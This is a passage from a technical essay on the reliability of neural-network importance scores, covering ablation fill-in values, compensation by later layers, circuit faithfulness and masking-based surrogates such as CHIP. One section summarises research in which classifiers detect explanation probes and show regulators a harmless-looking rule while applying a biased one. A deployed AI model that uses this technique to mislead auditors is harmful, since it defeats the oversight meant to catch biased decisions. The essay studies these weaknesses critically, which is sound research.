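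The best constant reverses the original ranking. If a₂ is fixed at 2 or anything higher, a₁ − a₂ is never positive, the second term stays silent, and every natural score survives. For a₁, no constant preserves both scores. With a₁ fixed at c, between 1 and 2, the network outputs 3 − 2c when a = 1 and c when a = 2, so the mean squared error is

½[4(c − 1)² + (2 − c)²]

This is smallest at c = 1.2, where it equals 0.4. Constants outside that range do worse.

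| Replacement value | Average drop, a₁ | Average drop, a₂ | Mean squared error, a₁ | Mean squared error, a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| Mean (1.5) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 1.125 |
| Best constant | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

Every row uses the same network, images and score. Only the replacement value differs, and it determines which channel comes first.

In Li and Janson's terms, all the damage from zeroing a₂ is spoofing of the second kind, because a₂ = 0 contradicts what a₁ conveys about the image. Even the best constant, 1.2, leaves some spoofing in the figure for a₁, because the second term is still active on images with a = 1. If it were inactive on those images, the best constant would be 1.5 and the error would be 0.25. Li and Janson acknowledge that their method doesn't remove spoofing entirely.

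The second term is zero on every natural image, so training does not determine its coefficient of 3. A network with a coefficient of 0.1 would give the same score on every natural image, but zeroing a₂ would then lower the score by only 0.15 on average, and a₁ would rank first by a factor of ten. Hase and colleagues describe this influence of initial weights for changes to a network's input, and here it applies to changes inside the network.

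Masking both channels at random doesn't help here, although it did help with the redundant channels in the max example. Suppose each channel is open half the time and the experimenter fits a linear model with a constant. Opening a₁ raises the score by a if a₂ is open but lowers it by 2a if a₂ is closed, so its average effect is −a/2. Opening a₂ raises the score by 3a if a₁ is open and does nothing otherwise, so its average effect is 1.5a. The model therefore gives a₁ a negative weight, even though a₁ supplies the whole natural score. With CHIP's sampler and its surrogate without a constant, a₁ also gets a negative weight for any σ, unless the L1 penalty is large enough to set the weight to zero.

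### Whether the second channel does real work

A defender of the weights can reply that a₂ matters because it keeps the second term inactive. Similarly, a retaining wall holds back soil even though nothing moves while it stands, and removing the wall is a reasonable way to find out what it was doing.

Trained networks do contain components that counteract others. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* examines how four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons account for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The experimenters varied these neurons' signal in steps, between its value on a true statement and its value on a matching false one, and measured how later components responded. Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 52 were counterweights, meaning that their contribution shifted towards supporting the verdict as the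 main signal weakened. The responses were nearly linear, and lines fitted at three signal levels predicted the responses at two intermediate levels fairly well. This suggests that the counterweights were already operating in the intact model and that ablation didn't switch them on.

Hooker and colleagues' artificial data contains a similar case. Each example has 16 features, of which only four carry information about the label, but all 16 share a source of noise. When they removed the 12 uninformative features first, a linear model lost accuracy quickly if they didn't retrain it, while retrained models lost none until the removals reached the informative features. They conclude that the test without retraining is misleading.

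The test without retraining arguably gave the right result about reliance, though. A least-squares model fitted to this data gives the 12 uninformative features nonzero weights because they let it estimate and subtract the shared noise. It does this on every example, so it relies on them. A newly trained model can manage without them, but that reflects the data rather than what the original model relies on.

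The reply is therefore sound for components that restrain something active on natural inputs, but on natural images a₂ has nothing to subtract. Even if the network needs a₂ to be at least as high as a₁, as the defender can still say, a constant value of 2 meets that need on every image, so the network doesn't need any information in a₂ about the particular image. The drop of 4.5 also doesn't measure how much a₂ contributes, because it is proportional to a coefficient that has no effect on the score of any natural image.

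The remaining claim is about what happens when a₂ is removed. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes a similarly limited claim about attention heads in reasoning models, treating a large drop after zeroing a group of heads only as evidence that the model depends on them under complete removal. Such a claim is useful, for instance before pruning a network, but it is weaker than the claim that the intact network uses a channel to classify images.

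### Classifiers built to mislead

The two-channel network is a toy example, but in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built working classifiers whose explanations depended on their behaviour away from real data. SHAP works much like LIME, but it uses game theory to choose how much each altered input counts. This makes the features' contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and an average prediction.

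Slack and colleagues imagine someone who wants to deploy a biased classifier and must let regulators probe it. The classifier contains a detector that judges whether an input is a real record or one altered by an explanation method. The classifier then applies a biased rule to real records and a harmless-looking rule to altered ones. Slack and colleagues trained the detector, a random forest of 100 decision trees, on real records and copies altered the way LIME or SHAP alters them.

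The experiments used records of 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants, with a tenth of each dataset held out for testing. The biased rule used only race in the first two datasets and only gender in the third. The harmless-looking rule used an invented feature unrelated to race in the first two, and the loan rate as a percentage of income in the third. The table shows how often this feature was ranked most important in place of race or gender, and how often the combined classifier still agreed with the biased rule on held-out records.

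| Dataset | LIME misled | SHAP misled | Agreement with biased rule, LIME version | Agreement with biased rule, SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Loan applicants | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

For one defendant, LIME's coefficient went from −0.42 to 0 for race and from 0 to 0.42 for the invented feature. SHAP was harder to mislead when the harmless-looking rule combined two invented features. Race stopped ranking first for only 67% of the defendants and 71% of the communities.

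The results for SHAP are less clear than they look. If the combined classifier disagrees with the biased rule on a quarter of the real communities, the detector must be sending many real records to the harmless-looking rule. SHAP's finding that the classifier uses the invented feature is then partly correct. LIME's results can't be explained this way, because the LIME versions of the classifier agreed with the biased rule on every held-out record.

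LIME gives extra weight to lightly altered inputs, but this didn't protect it from attack. Slack and colleagues varied the width of that weighting from about a fifth of its default value to somewhat above it, and the attack on the defendants data remained equally effective. CHIP's similar weighting can't make a fit reliable either if even light masking changes how the network behaves.

The detector does have to work well. On the defendants data, the attack on LIME succeeded once the detector's F1 score, which combines its rates of false alarms and misses into a number between 0 and 1, rose above about 0.8. The attack began to affect SHAP at about 0.45, but hiding race completely in SHAP's explanations required a very accurate detector.

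One reply is that these classifiers are adversarial constructions. Slack and colleagues designed the harmless-looking rule and trained a detector to decide when to use it, and ordinary training doesn't reward a network for learning either. Later work such as *SHLIME* (2025) also treats the result as an attack to defend against. The reply is right about the limits of Slack and colleagues' experiments, which provide no evidence on how often ordinary classifiers behave this way.

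However, it doesn't justify inferring reliance from weights. In the LIME experiments, the biased rule and its disguised version made identical decisions on every held-out record, yet LIME gave them very different explanations. So even when a model behaves well on real data, an explanation fitted to altered data may not describe that behaviour. Something similar can happen in an ordinary network without a detector, since one coefficient that training left unconstrained was enough in the two-channel example. Without a designer, such coefficients would probably distort the weights of many channels by different amounts rather than all shift weight to the same harmless-looking channel, and this would be harder to notice than a deliberate disguise.

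## The view that importance depends on the question asked

On the third view, the main source of trouble with importance scores is a mismatch between what they measure and what people want to know. A score measures the effect of a particular intervention on a particular output, and it is right or wrong only as an answer to a stated question. For example, LIME's explanations of Slack and colleagues' classifiers were fairly accurate about altered records, but they misled because a regulator wants to know how a classifier treats real people.

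### Harm relative to a claim

Grant and colleagues apply this idea to unnatural internal states. They call a change to a network's internal state behaviourally null if, for every state under consideration, the later computation gives the same output with and without the change. If a later unit adds two channels together, and an experimenter raises one by 1 and lowers the other by 1, the sum stays the same. The change doesn't undermine a claim about the unit's output, but it does undermine a claim about how much each channel passes to the unit, because both amounts have changed.

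They also argue that nobody can draw up a complete list of harmless changes. For any list, a researcher can loosen the claim so that it allows a change the list left out, and that change must then be added. An experimenter may even make a null change on purpose, to check that the later layers ignore it.

### Necessity, sufficiency and use

People who ask whether a channel is important may want to know any of three things:

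- **Necessity:** does the network lose the answer without this channel?
- **Sufficiency:** can this channel, with certain others, produce the answer when the rest are closed?
- **Use:** does the intact network draw on this channel when it classifies this image?

A small network shows how far the answers can diverge. It has one channel for stripes, one for a mane and one for a horse-like body, and it computes

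score = stripes + ReLU(mane − stripes) + body

The network classifies an image as a zebra if the score is above 3.5. For one photograph, the activations are 3, 2 and 2. The middle term is zero because the mane channel is weaker than the stripe channel, so the score is 3 + 0 + 2 = 5.

| Channel | Score if it alone is closed | Sufficient together with | Contribution in the intact network |
|---|---|---|---|
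| Stripes | 4 (zebra) | Body | 3 |
| Mane | 5 (zebra) | Body | 0 |
| Body | 3 (not zebra) | Stripes or mane | 2 |

The stripe channel supplies most of the score, and the mane channel contributes nothing on this photograph. But the stripe channel isn't necessary. When it is closed, the middle term becomes active, and the mane and body channels together are sufficient.

There are at least four defensible numbers for the importance of the stripe channel. It contributes 3 to the intact score, closing it lowers the score by 1, and closing it changes the answer not at all. A linear fit to random masks, with each channel open half the time, gives it 2. (The first two terms always add up to the larger of the two activations, so this is the max example in another form.)

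A channel's importance also depends on the fill-in value. Suppose the body channel has the value 2 on every image in the dataset. If it is set to zero, the network no longer recognizes the zebra, but replacing it with its mean changes nothing. The network depends on the constant 2, even though the channel carries no information that distinguishes one image from another.

### When later layers compensate

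Closing the stripe channel causes a drop of only 1 point because the mane term makes up the other 2. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation on a similar scale in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance to the model's top answer in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to that answer's logit, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in the logit when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts and let the later layers react.

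McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect to be at least as large, since ablating a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller. For example, when they ablated the attention heads in layer 18, those in layer 20 contributed more, while most other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP layers, which process each word position separately, normally push the top answer's logit down, but they pushed it down less after the ablation. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model had been trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause of such compensation.

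Later work confirms that compensation is common but incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) replaced the outputs of individual attention heads in several models. The models partly compensated for many heads in later layers, including some in the last layer of Pythia-1B. No attention or MLP layer follows those last-layer heads, so only the rescaling of the model's final state before it computes the logits could compensate for them.

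*Conditional Co-Ablation* studies how GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Three attention heads are largely responsible for writing that name. Removing all three changes the model's margin for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. The backups don't seem to respond to damage in general. When the experimenters removed other sets of three heads, matched for depth and for the damage they caused, their method ranked a backup above a non-backup only about 40% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

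The paper also proves that when researchers measure each component separately in the intact model, they may be unable to tell a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Someone predicting the effects of damage could therefore miss the backup, but the result is arguably right for someone asking what the intact model uses, since the backup isn't yet doing anything.

A small ablation effect is therefore ambiguous, as McGrath and colleagues show with two toy circuits. In both, a component passes on a signal u, and removing the component leaves the output unchanged, so the ablation effect is zero. In the repair circuit, the component supplies the entire output, u, and a backup supplies u once the component is removed. In the erasure circuit, a later part always subtracts whatever the component passes on, so the component makes no net difference and the output is zero with or without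 it.

Researchers disagree about which circuit real models resemble more. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* attributes apparent repair to counterweights. One of them, a neuron in the model Gemma-2-9B, contributes −2.1 in the intact model, opposing the correct verdict. Its contribution rose steadily to +3.9 as the experimenters pushed the main signal further from its natural value. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the Mary-and-John task also behaved as counterweights.

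If this account is right, ablation understates importance less than it seems to. A component that adds 3 while a counterweight subtracts 2 has a net effect of 1, and ablation correctly shows a drop of 1. With a dormant backup, as in the zebra network, the same drop understates a contribution of 3.

All this evidence comes from language models, in which each layer adds its output to a running total that every later layer receives. VGG16, by contrast, passes each layer's output only to the next layer. Layers after CHIP's closed gates may well compensate too, but the 70% figure can't be used to estimate how much.

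### How scores change with the ablation

A circuit is a part of a model that supposedly does a particular task by itself. To test one, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's performance remains. They call this the circuit's faithfulness. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retested a well-known circuit for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2. Its discoverers had reported that the circuit preserved 87% of the full model's margin between the right and the wrong name.

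That figure depended on several seemingly technical choices. The discoverers had replaced the outputs of whole components with their means, and had left the circuit's components intact only at the word positions where the circuit was supposed to use them. Ablating connections between components, rather than whole components, raised the score substantially. Using values from another prompt instead of means tended to lower it, as did ignoring word positions. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit alone did better than the full model, and others gave scores below zero, meaning its output favored the wrong name. Even averaging the percentages for individual prompts, rather than dividing one average margin by the other, made a large difference.

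Some of this variation could be noise, but Miller and colleagues also found a disagreement that no amount of data would remove. They studied a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program that computes the share of x's among the characters so far. One connection in it carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Zeroing the connection destroys that information, so by that test the connection belongs to the circuit. Replacing its value with the value from another input changes nothing, so by that test it doesn't. Both answers are correct, and which one applies depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task. The same is true of the body channel that is always at 2.

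Replacement values can also add information. In another test, a model had to say which of three sports a named player plays. When all its activations were replaced with means, it was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. When they were replaced with activations from a prompt about a player of a different sport, it was never right. In Li and Janson's terms, the means delete the information about the player, while the other prompt's activations also spoof it.

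Zeroing also amounts to a different intervention on different inputs. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* puts each replacement value on a scale where +1 is a neuron's natural value, −1 is its value on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and 0 is the midpoint. If a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one, zeroing it on the true statement puts it at −3 on this scale, far beyond the false statement's −1. If the two activations are 1 and −1, zeroing puts it at 0 and removes exactly the difference between true and false.

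Some conclusions don't change with the fill-in value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested whether circuits for six tasks in five language models were specific to their tasks. For circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, zeroing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing the other tasks' circuits did on average. For circuits made of single neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. Large components can therefore be necessary for a task without being specific to it, much like the general-purpose heads that Bair and colleagues filtered out.

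The researchers then repeated their main experiments with mean ablation. The differences became 1.6 and 36.1 points, and for the large components, the accuracy drops under the two kinds of ablation correlated at 0.97. The fill-in value thus made little difference to the main conclusions, although it changed some results for individual models.

The method used to find the circuits mattered much more. A second method gave a difference of 5.4 points for large components. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. Whether a choice affects the answer has to be measured case by case, and the third view doesn't justify assuming that it always does.

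### Whether this view could excuse any result

One objection to this view is that it makes importance scores impossible to refute. If a score doesn't show what the network uses, its defender can say that it was the answer to a different question. For example, CHIP's weights measure roughly how much a unit of a channel's average activation adds to a class's probability across networks with a random share of the layer closed. Evidence about the intact network could not show that this measurement is wrong.

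Grant and colleagues' argument about harmless changes implies that loosening a claim can turn a harmful departure into a harmless one. A researcher who loosens the claim after seeing the results can therefore defend almost any claim. The remedy is to state the claim before seeing the results, including the output, the images and the fill-in value, and then keep to it. Miller and colleagues likewise ask researchers to describe their procedure precisely and to consider which task they expect a circuit to perform.

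Once the question is fixed, a score can be wrong. If the question is what the intact zebra network uses on that photograph, the fit to random masks gives two of the three channels the wrong score. The mane channel gets 1 instead of 0, and the stripe channel gets 2 instead of 3.

Cui and colleagues present CHIP's weights as an interpretation of how the network classifies images, and they draw their saliency maps using activations from the intact network. Few people would care about the weights if they described only masked networks. So it is fair to judge them by whether they show what the intact network uses on natural images.

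Once that question is fixed, the remaining disagreement is largely factual and concerns three points. The first is whether fitting a linear surrogate to random masks recovers each channel's contribution or blends it with the effects of other closed channels. The second is how much unnatural states distort the result. Proponents of the first view expect little distortion, while proponents of the second expect a great deal. The third is whether a masked network reaches its answer by the same internal route as the intact one, or by a route that is inactive on real photographs.

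## What the random masks and the linear fit add to the estimate

Even if later layers responded sensibly to every combination of open and closed channels, a channel's fitted weight could differ from what the channel contributes in the intact network. The weight also depends on how many other channels the experimenter closes and on the form of the model fitted to the results.

### The masking rate

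Cui and colleagues draw the number of open channels uniformly, so in a layer of 512 channels, masks close half of them on average. A mask that closes only one channel, the smallest change to the intact network, comes up about once in 513 draws. Even a class with 130,000 masked runs on its own images gets only about 253 such masks, fewer than one for every two channels. The fit therefore estimates a channel's importance almost entirely from networks that are missing many other channels too.

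The proximity weight for a mask that closes m channels is exp(−m/σ²), so masks that close fewer channels count more. LIME can use the same formula, and Tan, Tian and Li (2023) prove in *GLIME* that weighting the masks is equivalent to drawing them from a different distribution without weights, provided the penalty is rescaled. Under the equivalent distribution for CHIP, a mask closes m channels with probability proportional to exp(−m/σ²). The table shows the effect for 512 channels.

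| σ² | Average number closed | Share of the layer | Weight on masks that close one channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1% | 23% |
| 50 | about 50 | 10% | 1.9% |
| 512 | about 214 | 42% | 0.3% |
| No weighting | 256 | 50% | 0.2% |

The paper gives no value for σ, so CHIP's weights could describe networks missing a tenth of a layer or two fifths of it. Shah and colleagues, by contrast, treat the share of ablated components as an explicit setting of COAR and study the effect of varying it.

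Borrowing a value of σ from LIME wouldn't help, because the effect of σ depends on how the masks are drawn. LIME hides each patch with probability 1/2, and Tan and colleagues show that the weighting raises the probability that a patch stays visible from 1/2 to 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)). With σ² = 50 this is 0.505, so after weighting the masks would still hide 49.5% of the patches on average. With CHIP's sampler, the same σ² gives masks that hide 10% on average.

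Tan and colleagues also find that a small σ can make LIME's explanations unstable. With LIME's default of σ = 0.25 and 20 patches, a mask that hides half the patches has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. The penalty then outweighs the data and pushes the coefficients towards zero. In one example, two runs with different random seeds gave clearly different explanations, although each used 16,384 masks.

CHIP probably avoids the worst of this, because it draws light masks far more often than coin tosses would. But σ still affects how strong its penalty is, and so can affect how many channels get a weight of zero. The total weight on the masks is about a sixth as large at σ² = 50 as at σ² = 512, so the same λ is about six times as strong relative to that total.

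### What the coefficients converge to

More masks would make the weights more precise, but they would not remove the dependence on the masking rate. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, prove that LIME's coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of masks grows. When σ is so large that all masks count equally, the coefficient of patch j approaches

βⱼ = 2(E[f | zⱼ = 1] − E[f])

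where f is the classifier's output, zⱼ = 1 means that the patch is visible, and E is the average over masks. Since half the masks show the patch, this is the average output with the patch minus the average output without it.

Game theorists call this number the Banzhaf value, the average effect of adding one player to a team when every possible team of the other players is equally likely. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) proves that an unweighted linear fit with a constant always produces it. If each player joins with a fixed probability other than one half, the best linear fit gives a weighted version, which *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) analyses. The masking rate therefore helps define what the fit measures.

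An example from Garreau and Mardaoui shows how much this can matter. A detector outputs 1 if a complete shape is visible and 0 otherwise, and the shape covers p patches. With a large σ, each of these patches gets a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1). If there are four patches, each coefficient is only about 1/8, although hiding any one of the patches would lower the output on the original image from 1 to 0. Garreau and Mardaoui find the coefficients reasonable because they are equal for all the patches in the shape and zero for irrelevant patches.

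The same calculation works for channels. If the experimenter closes each channel independently with probability r, and the network's output includes a term worth 1 only when all four channels in a group are open, the linear fit gives each of those four a coefficient of (1 − r)³. If the output also includes a term worth 1 when at least one of two other, redundant channels is open, each of those two gets a coefficient of r, because closing it matters only when the other is closed.

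| Share of channels closed | Weight of a channel in the group of four | Weight of a redundant channel |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| 42% | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.13 | 0.50 |

As masking gets heavier, the ranking shifts from favouring channels that only work together to favouring channels that can replace each other. It reverses at a masking rate of about 32%, which lies between the average rates for σ² = 50 and σ² = 512. This happens even though nothing in this example responds strangely to a mask.

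The gates in CHIP's masks aren't independent. The number of open channels varies so widely between masks that one channel being open makes others more likely to be open too. Before any weighting, each of the other channels is open in two thirds of the masks that leave a given channel open, but in only one third of the masks that close it. A simple comparison of predictions with and without the channel would therefore credit it with part of the other channels' effects. The regression can correct for this, but only to the extent that the channels' effects are additive.

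When the model is linear, Garreau and Mardaoui show that each image coefficient equals the model's own weights times the change in pixel values, whatever the value of σ. But for LIME on tables of numbers, *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) found that the width of the proximity weighting can matter even for a linear model. The model it tested was 10x₁ − 10x₂, which ignored eight other features. At a width of 1, the coefficients for x₁ and x₂ were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model is equally sensitive to both. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient for x₂ disappeared.

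This happens because LIME for tables sorts each feature's values into bins and records only whether a sample falls into the same bin as the original. CHIP doesn't use bins, so its weights shouldn't vanish in this way. Garreau and von Luxburg also say that their theory provides no principled way to choose the width, and CHIP lacks one too. Their follow-up, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), again finds that LIME ignores features that a linear function doesn't use, but reports misleading artefacts for models that divide the input space into regions.

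### Shapley values

The Shapley value is the best-known alternative to the Banzhaf value. To compute it for a channel, we open all the channels one by one in a random order, record how much the output changes when that channel opens, and average over orders. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (Faigle and Grabisch, 2016) explains that the team of channels already open is then equally likely to be any size, and that all teams of a given size are equally likely.

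CHIP's sampler is similar, but its weights aren't Shapley values. The Shapley value averages differences between pairs of networks that differ in one channel, while CHIP infers such differences from unpaired masks. A linear fit can yield Shapley values only if the masks are weighted correctly and the values are required to add up to the full output. In the SHAP weighting given by Tan and colleagues, the masks that leave s of K channels open get a combined weight proportional to 1/(s(K − s)). In a layer of 512 channels, the masks that close one channel therefore have a combined weight about 128 times that of the masks that close 256. In CHIP, the two groups count equally before the proximity weighting.

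Shapley values also give credit to channels that the intact network doesn't use. A channel is guaranteed a value of zero only if it makes no difference in any masked network. In the zebra network with stripe, mane and body channels, the mane channel has a Shapley value of 1, the same as in the linear fit, although it contributes nothing to the intact score.

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) estimates Shapley values for 17,216 filters in an Inception-v3 network trained on ImageNet, dividing the network's accuracy among the filters. It replaces a removed filter's output with the filter's mean output over validation images, which keeps the average signal to the next layer the same.

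Ghorbani and Zou found that a few filters mattered far more than the rest. Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, removing the top twenty cut it to 8%, and removing the top thirty reduced the network to guessing. Removing twenty random filters made no difference. Reducing the network to guessing took about twice as many filters when they were chosen by conductance, a gradient-based measure that Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed. For the class "carousel", removing the twenty highest-ranked class-specific filters cut accuracy to 8% when Shapley values set the ranking and to 40% when conductance did, though this test used only 25 images.

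The test suits Neuron Shapley because it removes many filters together, and Neuron Shapley averages over removals of this kind, while conductance doesn't involve removing filters. The results show that Shapley values are good at finding filters whose joint removal does a lot of damage, which is a narrower claim than saying the intact network relies on those filters.

In practice, Neuron Shapley also covers a much narrower range of masks than its definition suggests. Removing a random 10% or so of Inception-v3's filters breaks the network. To save time, Ghorbani and Zou stop removing filters in each random order once accuracy falls below a threshold, and they count the remaining filters, typically more than 90% of the total, as contributing nothing in that order. The ranking therefore mostly reflects networks missing up to about a tenth of their filters.

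The 10% figure doesn't apply to CHIP, which masks one layer at a time and sets closed channels to zero. But if VGG16's predictions collapsed at a similar rate, most of CHIP's unweighted runs would come from networks that no longer predicted the class.

### Activations as inputs to the regression

The theory of LIME covers fits to a single image, where the mask is the only input. CHIP's inputs also vary from image to image, so its weights can pick up correlations in ordinary photographs.

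For example, suppose a network gives "zebra" a probability of 0.9 whenever its stripe channel is active and 0 otherwise, and its grass channel has no connection to the output. In a close-up photograph, the stripe channel has a pooled activation of 3 and the grass channel 0. In a distant shot, where the zebra fills less of the picture, the stripe channel has 1 and the grass channel 2. The unmasked network gives "zebra" a probability of 0.9 in both photographs, so CHIP weights them equally.

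The experimenter closes each channel independently with a fixed probability and finds the two weights by least squares. The fit has no constant term, as in CHIP, and no penalty, for simplicity.

| Share of channels closed | Stripe weight | Grass weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The grass channel gets a positive weight even though it does nothing. To predict 0.9, the stripe channel would need a weight of 0.3 on the close-up and 0.9 on the distant shot. No single weight can do both, so the fit uses the grass channel to make up the shortfall on the distant shot. Without masks, a weight of 0.3 on each channel predicts the output for both photographs perfectly, and grass accounts for two thirds of the prediction on the distant shot.

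Masks reduce this error because they sometimes close the grass channel without changing the probability. Lighter masking provides less of this evidence, so the error grows as the masked networks get closer to the intact one. This is a problem for CHIP because a small σ seems the natural way to avoid the distortions of heavy masking. If σ is too small, the fit becomes an ordinary regression on unmasked photographs and loses the advantage of intervening on the network.

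Adding a constant doesn't solve the problem. With half the channels closed, it lowers the grass weight only from 0.14 to 0.11. A strong enough L1 penalty would set the grass weight to zero at all three masking rates, but would also shrink the stripe weight. Fitting each photograph separately, with only the mask as input, gives the stripe channel a weight of 0.9 and the grass channel a weight of 0 on both. This holds at any masking rate that closes each channel in some masks and leaves it open in others.

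The error also disappears if the probability is exactly proportional to the stripe activation, because one weight then fits both photographs. The size of CHIP's error in practice therefore depends on how far VGG16's probabilities depart from a straight line, which Cui and colleagues don't report.

### A straight line with no constant

Probabilities level off as they approach 1, but a linear surrogate can't. As a simplified case, suppose that all 512 channels have an activation of 1, and that the network gives a class a probability of 0.9 when at most 10% of them are closed, and 0 otherwise. For the intact network, CHIP's best-fitting line through the origin predicts a probability of 0.26 without proximity weighting and 0.67 with σ² = 50, both well below the actual 0.9.

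Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments on real classifiers suggest that LIME's coefficients likewise reflect more than the area around the original image. They note that gradients can be close to zero where a network is confident, so they averaged the gradients along a straight path from the original image to a version with every patch replaced. This gives an importance score called integrated gradients.

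They then compared the five patches that each method ranked most important, dividing the number of patches on both lists by the number on at least one. Random lists would score about 0.05. The score was 0.99 for a very simple network on small photographs. It was 0.43 for MobileNetV2 and 0.35 for Inception-v3, two classifiers of ordinary photographs. The agreement is far better than chance but weaker in more complex networks, and the coefficients differed considerably even where the rankings agreed. To the extent that the methods agree, LIME's coefficients describe the classifier's average behaviour between the intact image and the fully masked one.

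The missing constant causes a further error. If a network gives a class a probability of 0.2 whatever the mask, no channel matters to that probability. A fit with a constant would set the constant to 0.2 and every weight to zero. CHIP's fit has no constant, so with 512 equally active channels and no proximity weighting or penalty, it gives every channel the same small positive weight. Together these weights predict a probability of about 0.3 for the intact network instead of 0.2.

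This is unlikely to matter much for most ImageNet classes. The probabilities of the 1,000 classes must add up to one, so only a few classes can have a high probability when every channel is closed. It could matter for any class that the network tends to predict when it has little information.

### The L1 penalty and similar channels

The L1 penalty applies to a channel's weight, not to its contribution, which is the weight times the activation. To contribute 0.2, a channel with an activation of 4 needs a weight of 0.05, while a channel with an activation of 0.5 needs a weight of 0.4. The second channel adds eight times as much to the penalty, so it is more likely to end up with a weight of zero. Researchers often avoid this by rescaling the inputs before fitting, but Cui and colleagues don't describe doing so.

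Unequal activations also affect which of two similar channels the fit keeps. Suppose two channels respond to the same stripes, with activations of 1 and 2 on every zebra photograph, and each adds 0.3 to the probability. The correct weights are 0.3 and 0.15, with a penalty proportional to 0.45. Weights of 0 and 0.3 give the same prediction for the intact network, but with a penalty proportional to only 0.3. If the fit used only photographs run through the intact network, any penalty, however small, would give the first channel a weight of 0, although the network relies on both equally.

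Masks provide evidence against that solution. Closing only the first channel lowers the probability by 0.3, but weights of 0 and 0.3 predict no change. Whether this evidence outweighs the penalty depends on λ and on how often the masks close one channel but not the other, which depends on σ. CHIP may therefore give a weight of zero to a channel that the network uses as much as a similar channel with a large weight.

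## How unnatural masked activations are, and how much the fill-in value matters

A missing constant or a penalty can distort CHIP's weights even if every masked network is in a state that some photograph could produce. If the masks also create states that no photograph produces, the masked networks' predictions may mislead, no matter how well the surrogate fits them.

### When combining natural values gives an unnatural state

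Grant and colleagues consider combining some coordinates of a network's internal state from one input with the remaining coordinates from another. Suppose a layer has two channels, and its natural states fill a disc of radius r. One input puts the state at the far right of the disc, and another puts it at the top. Combining the first channel's value from the first input with the second channel's value from the second input gives a state r to the right of the centre and r above it. This state is r√2 from the centre, so it lies outside the disc, even though each value is natural on its own.

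They prove that such exchanges always produce natural states only if the set of natural states contains every combination of the values its channels can take separately. If the set is also convex, with no holes or dents, it must be a box with sides parallel to the channel axes. Trained networks are unlikely to meet this condition, because their channels respond to related features.

The theorem guarantees that some exchanges leave the natural set, but not that most do. If we draw two states uniformly at random from the disc and exchange one coordinate, the result lies outside the disc only about 9% of the time. With hundreds of related channels, the share is probably much higher.

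The proof also doesn't directly cover zeroing, because it concerns values taken from other natural states. Zero can be a better or worse choice than those. Suppose the activations of two channels are never negative and their natural states fill a quarter disc with its corner at zero. Zeroing either channel then always gives another natural state, while swapping in a value from another natural state sometimes doesn't. But if the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (3, 3), zeroing a channel puts the state at least 3 from the centre, while a swap puts it at most 1.41 away. Replacing the channel with its mean, 3, keeps the state inside the disc. How far CHIP's masks move a network from its natural states therefore depends on how often its channels are naturally zero, and on which other channels are active at those times.

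Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common interventions move the internal states of language models. One adds the average difference between two kinds of state, another rebuilds a state from a limited set of learned features, and a third swaps a learned direction between two inputs. For each, they computed the earth mover's distance, roughly the average distance the altered states would have to move to match the natural ones. All three distances were larger than the distance between two samples of natural states. They caution that this doesn't make the methods or the conclusions drawn from them wrong. None of the three interventions closes channels, so we can't infer from these measurements how far CHIP's masks move VGG16's internal states.

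In a small classifier trained on artificial data, they also varied the distance by changing how they chose which directions to exchange. One method gave a distance of 0.032, and another gave 0.007. The intervention produced the intended answer more than 99% of the time with both methods, so its success was little evidence of how natural the altered states were.

### Harmless and pernicious departures

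Whether an unnatural activation matters depends on how later layers use it. In one of Grant and colleagues' harmless examples, later layers use only the sign of a quantity. Lowering that quantity from 5 to 2 doesn't change the output, even if 2 never occurs together with the network's other activations. Zero would be a less safe replacement, because it lies on the boundary between positive and negative.

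Their example of a pernicious departure is a small network with four inputs, h₁ to h₄, and three hidden units. It chooses class A if the hidden units add up to more than zero. One of them computes

ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

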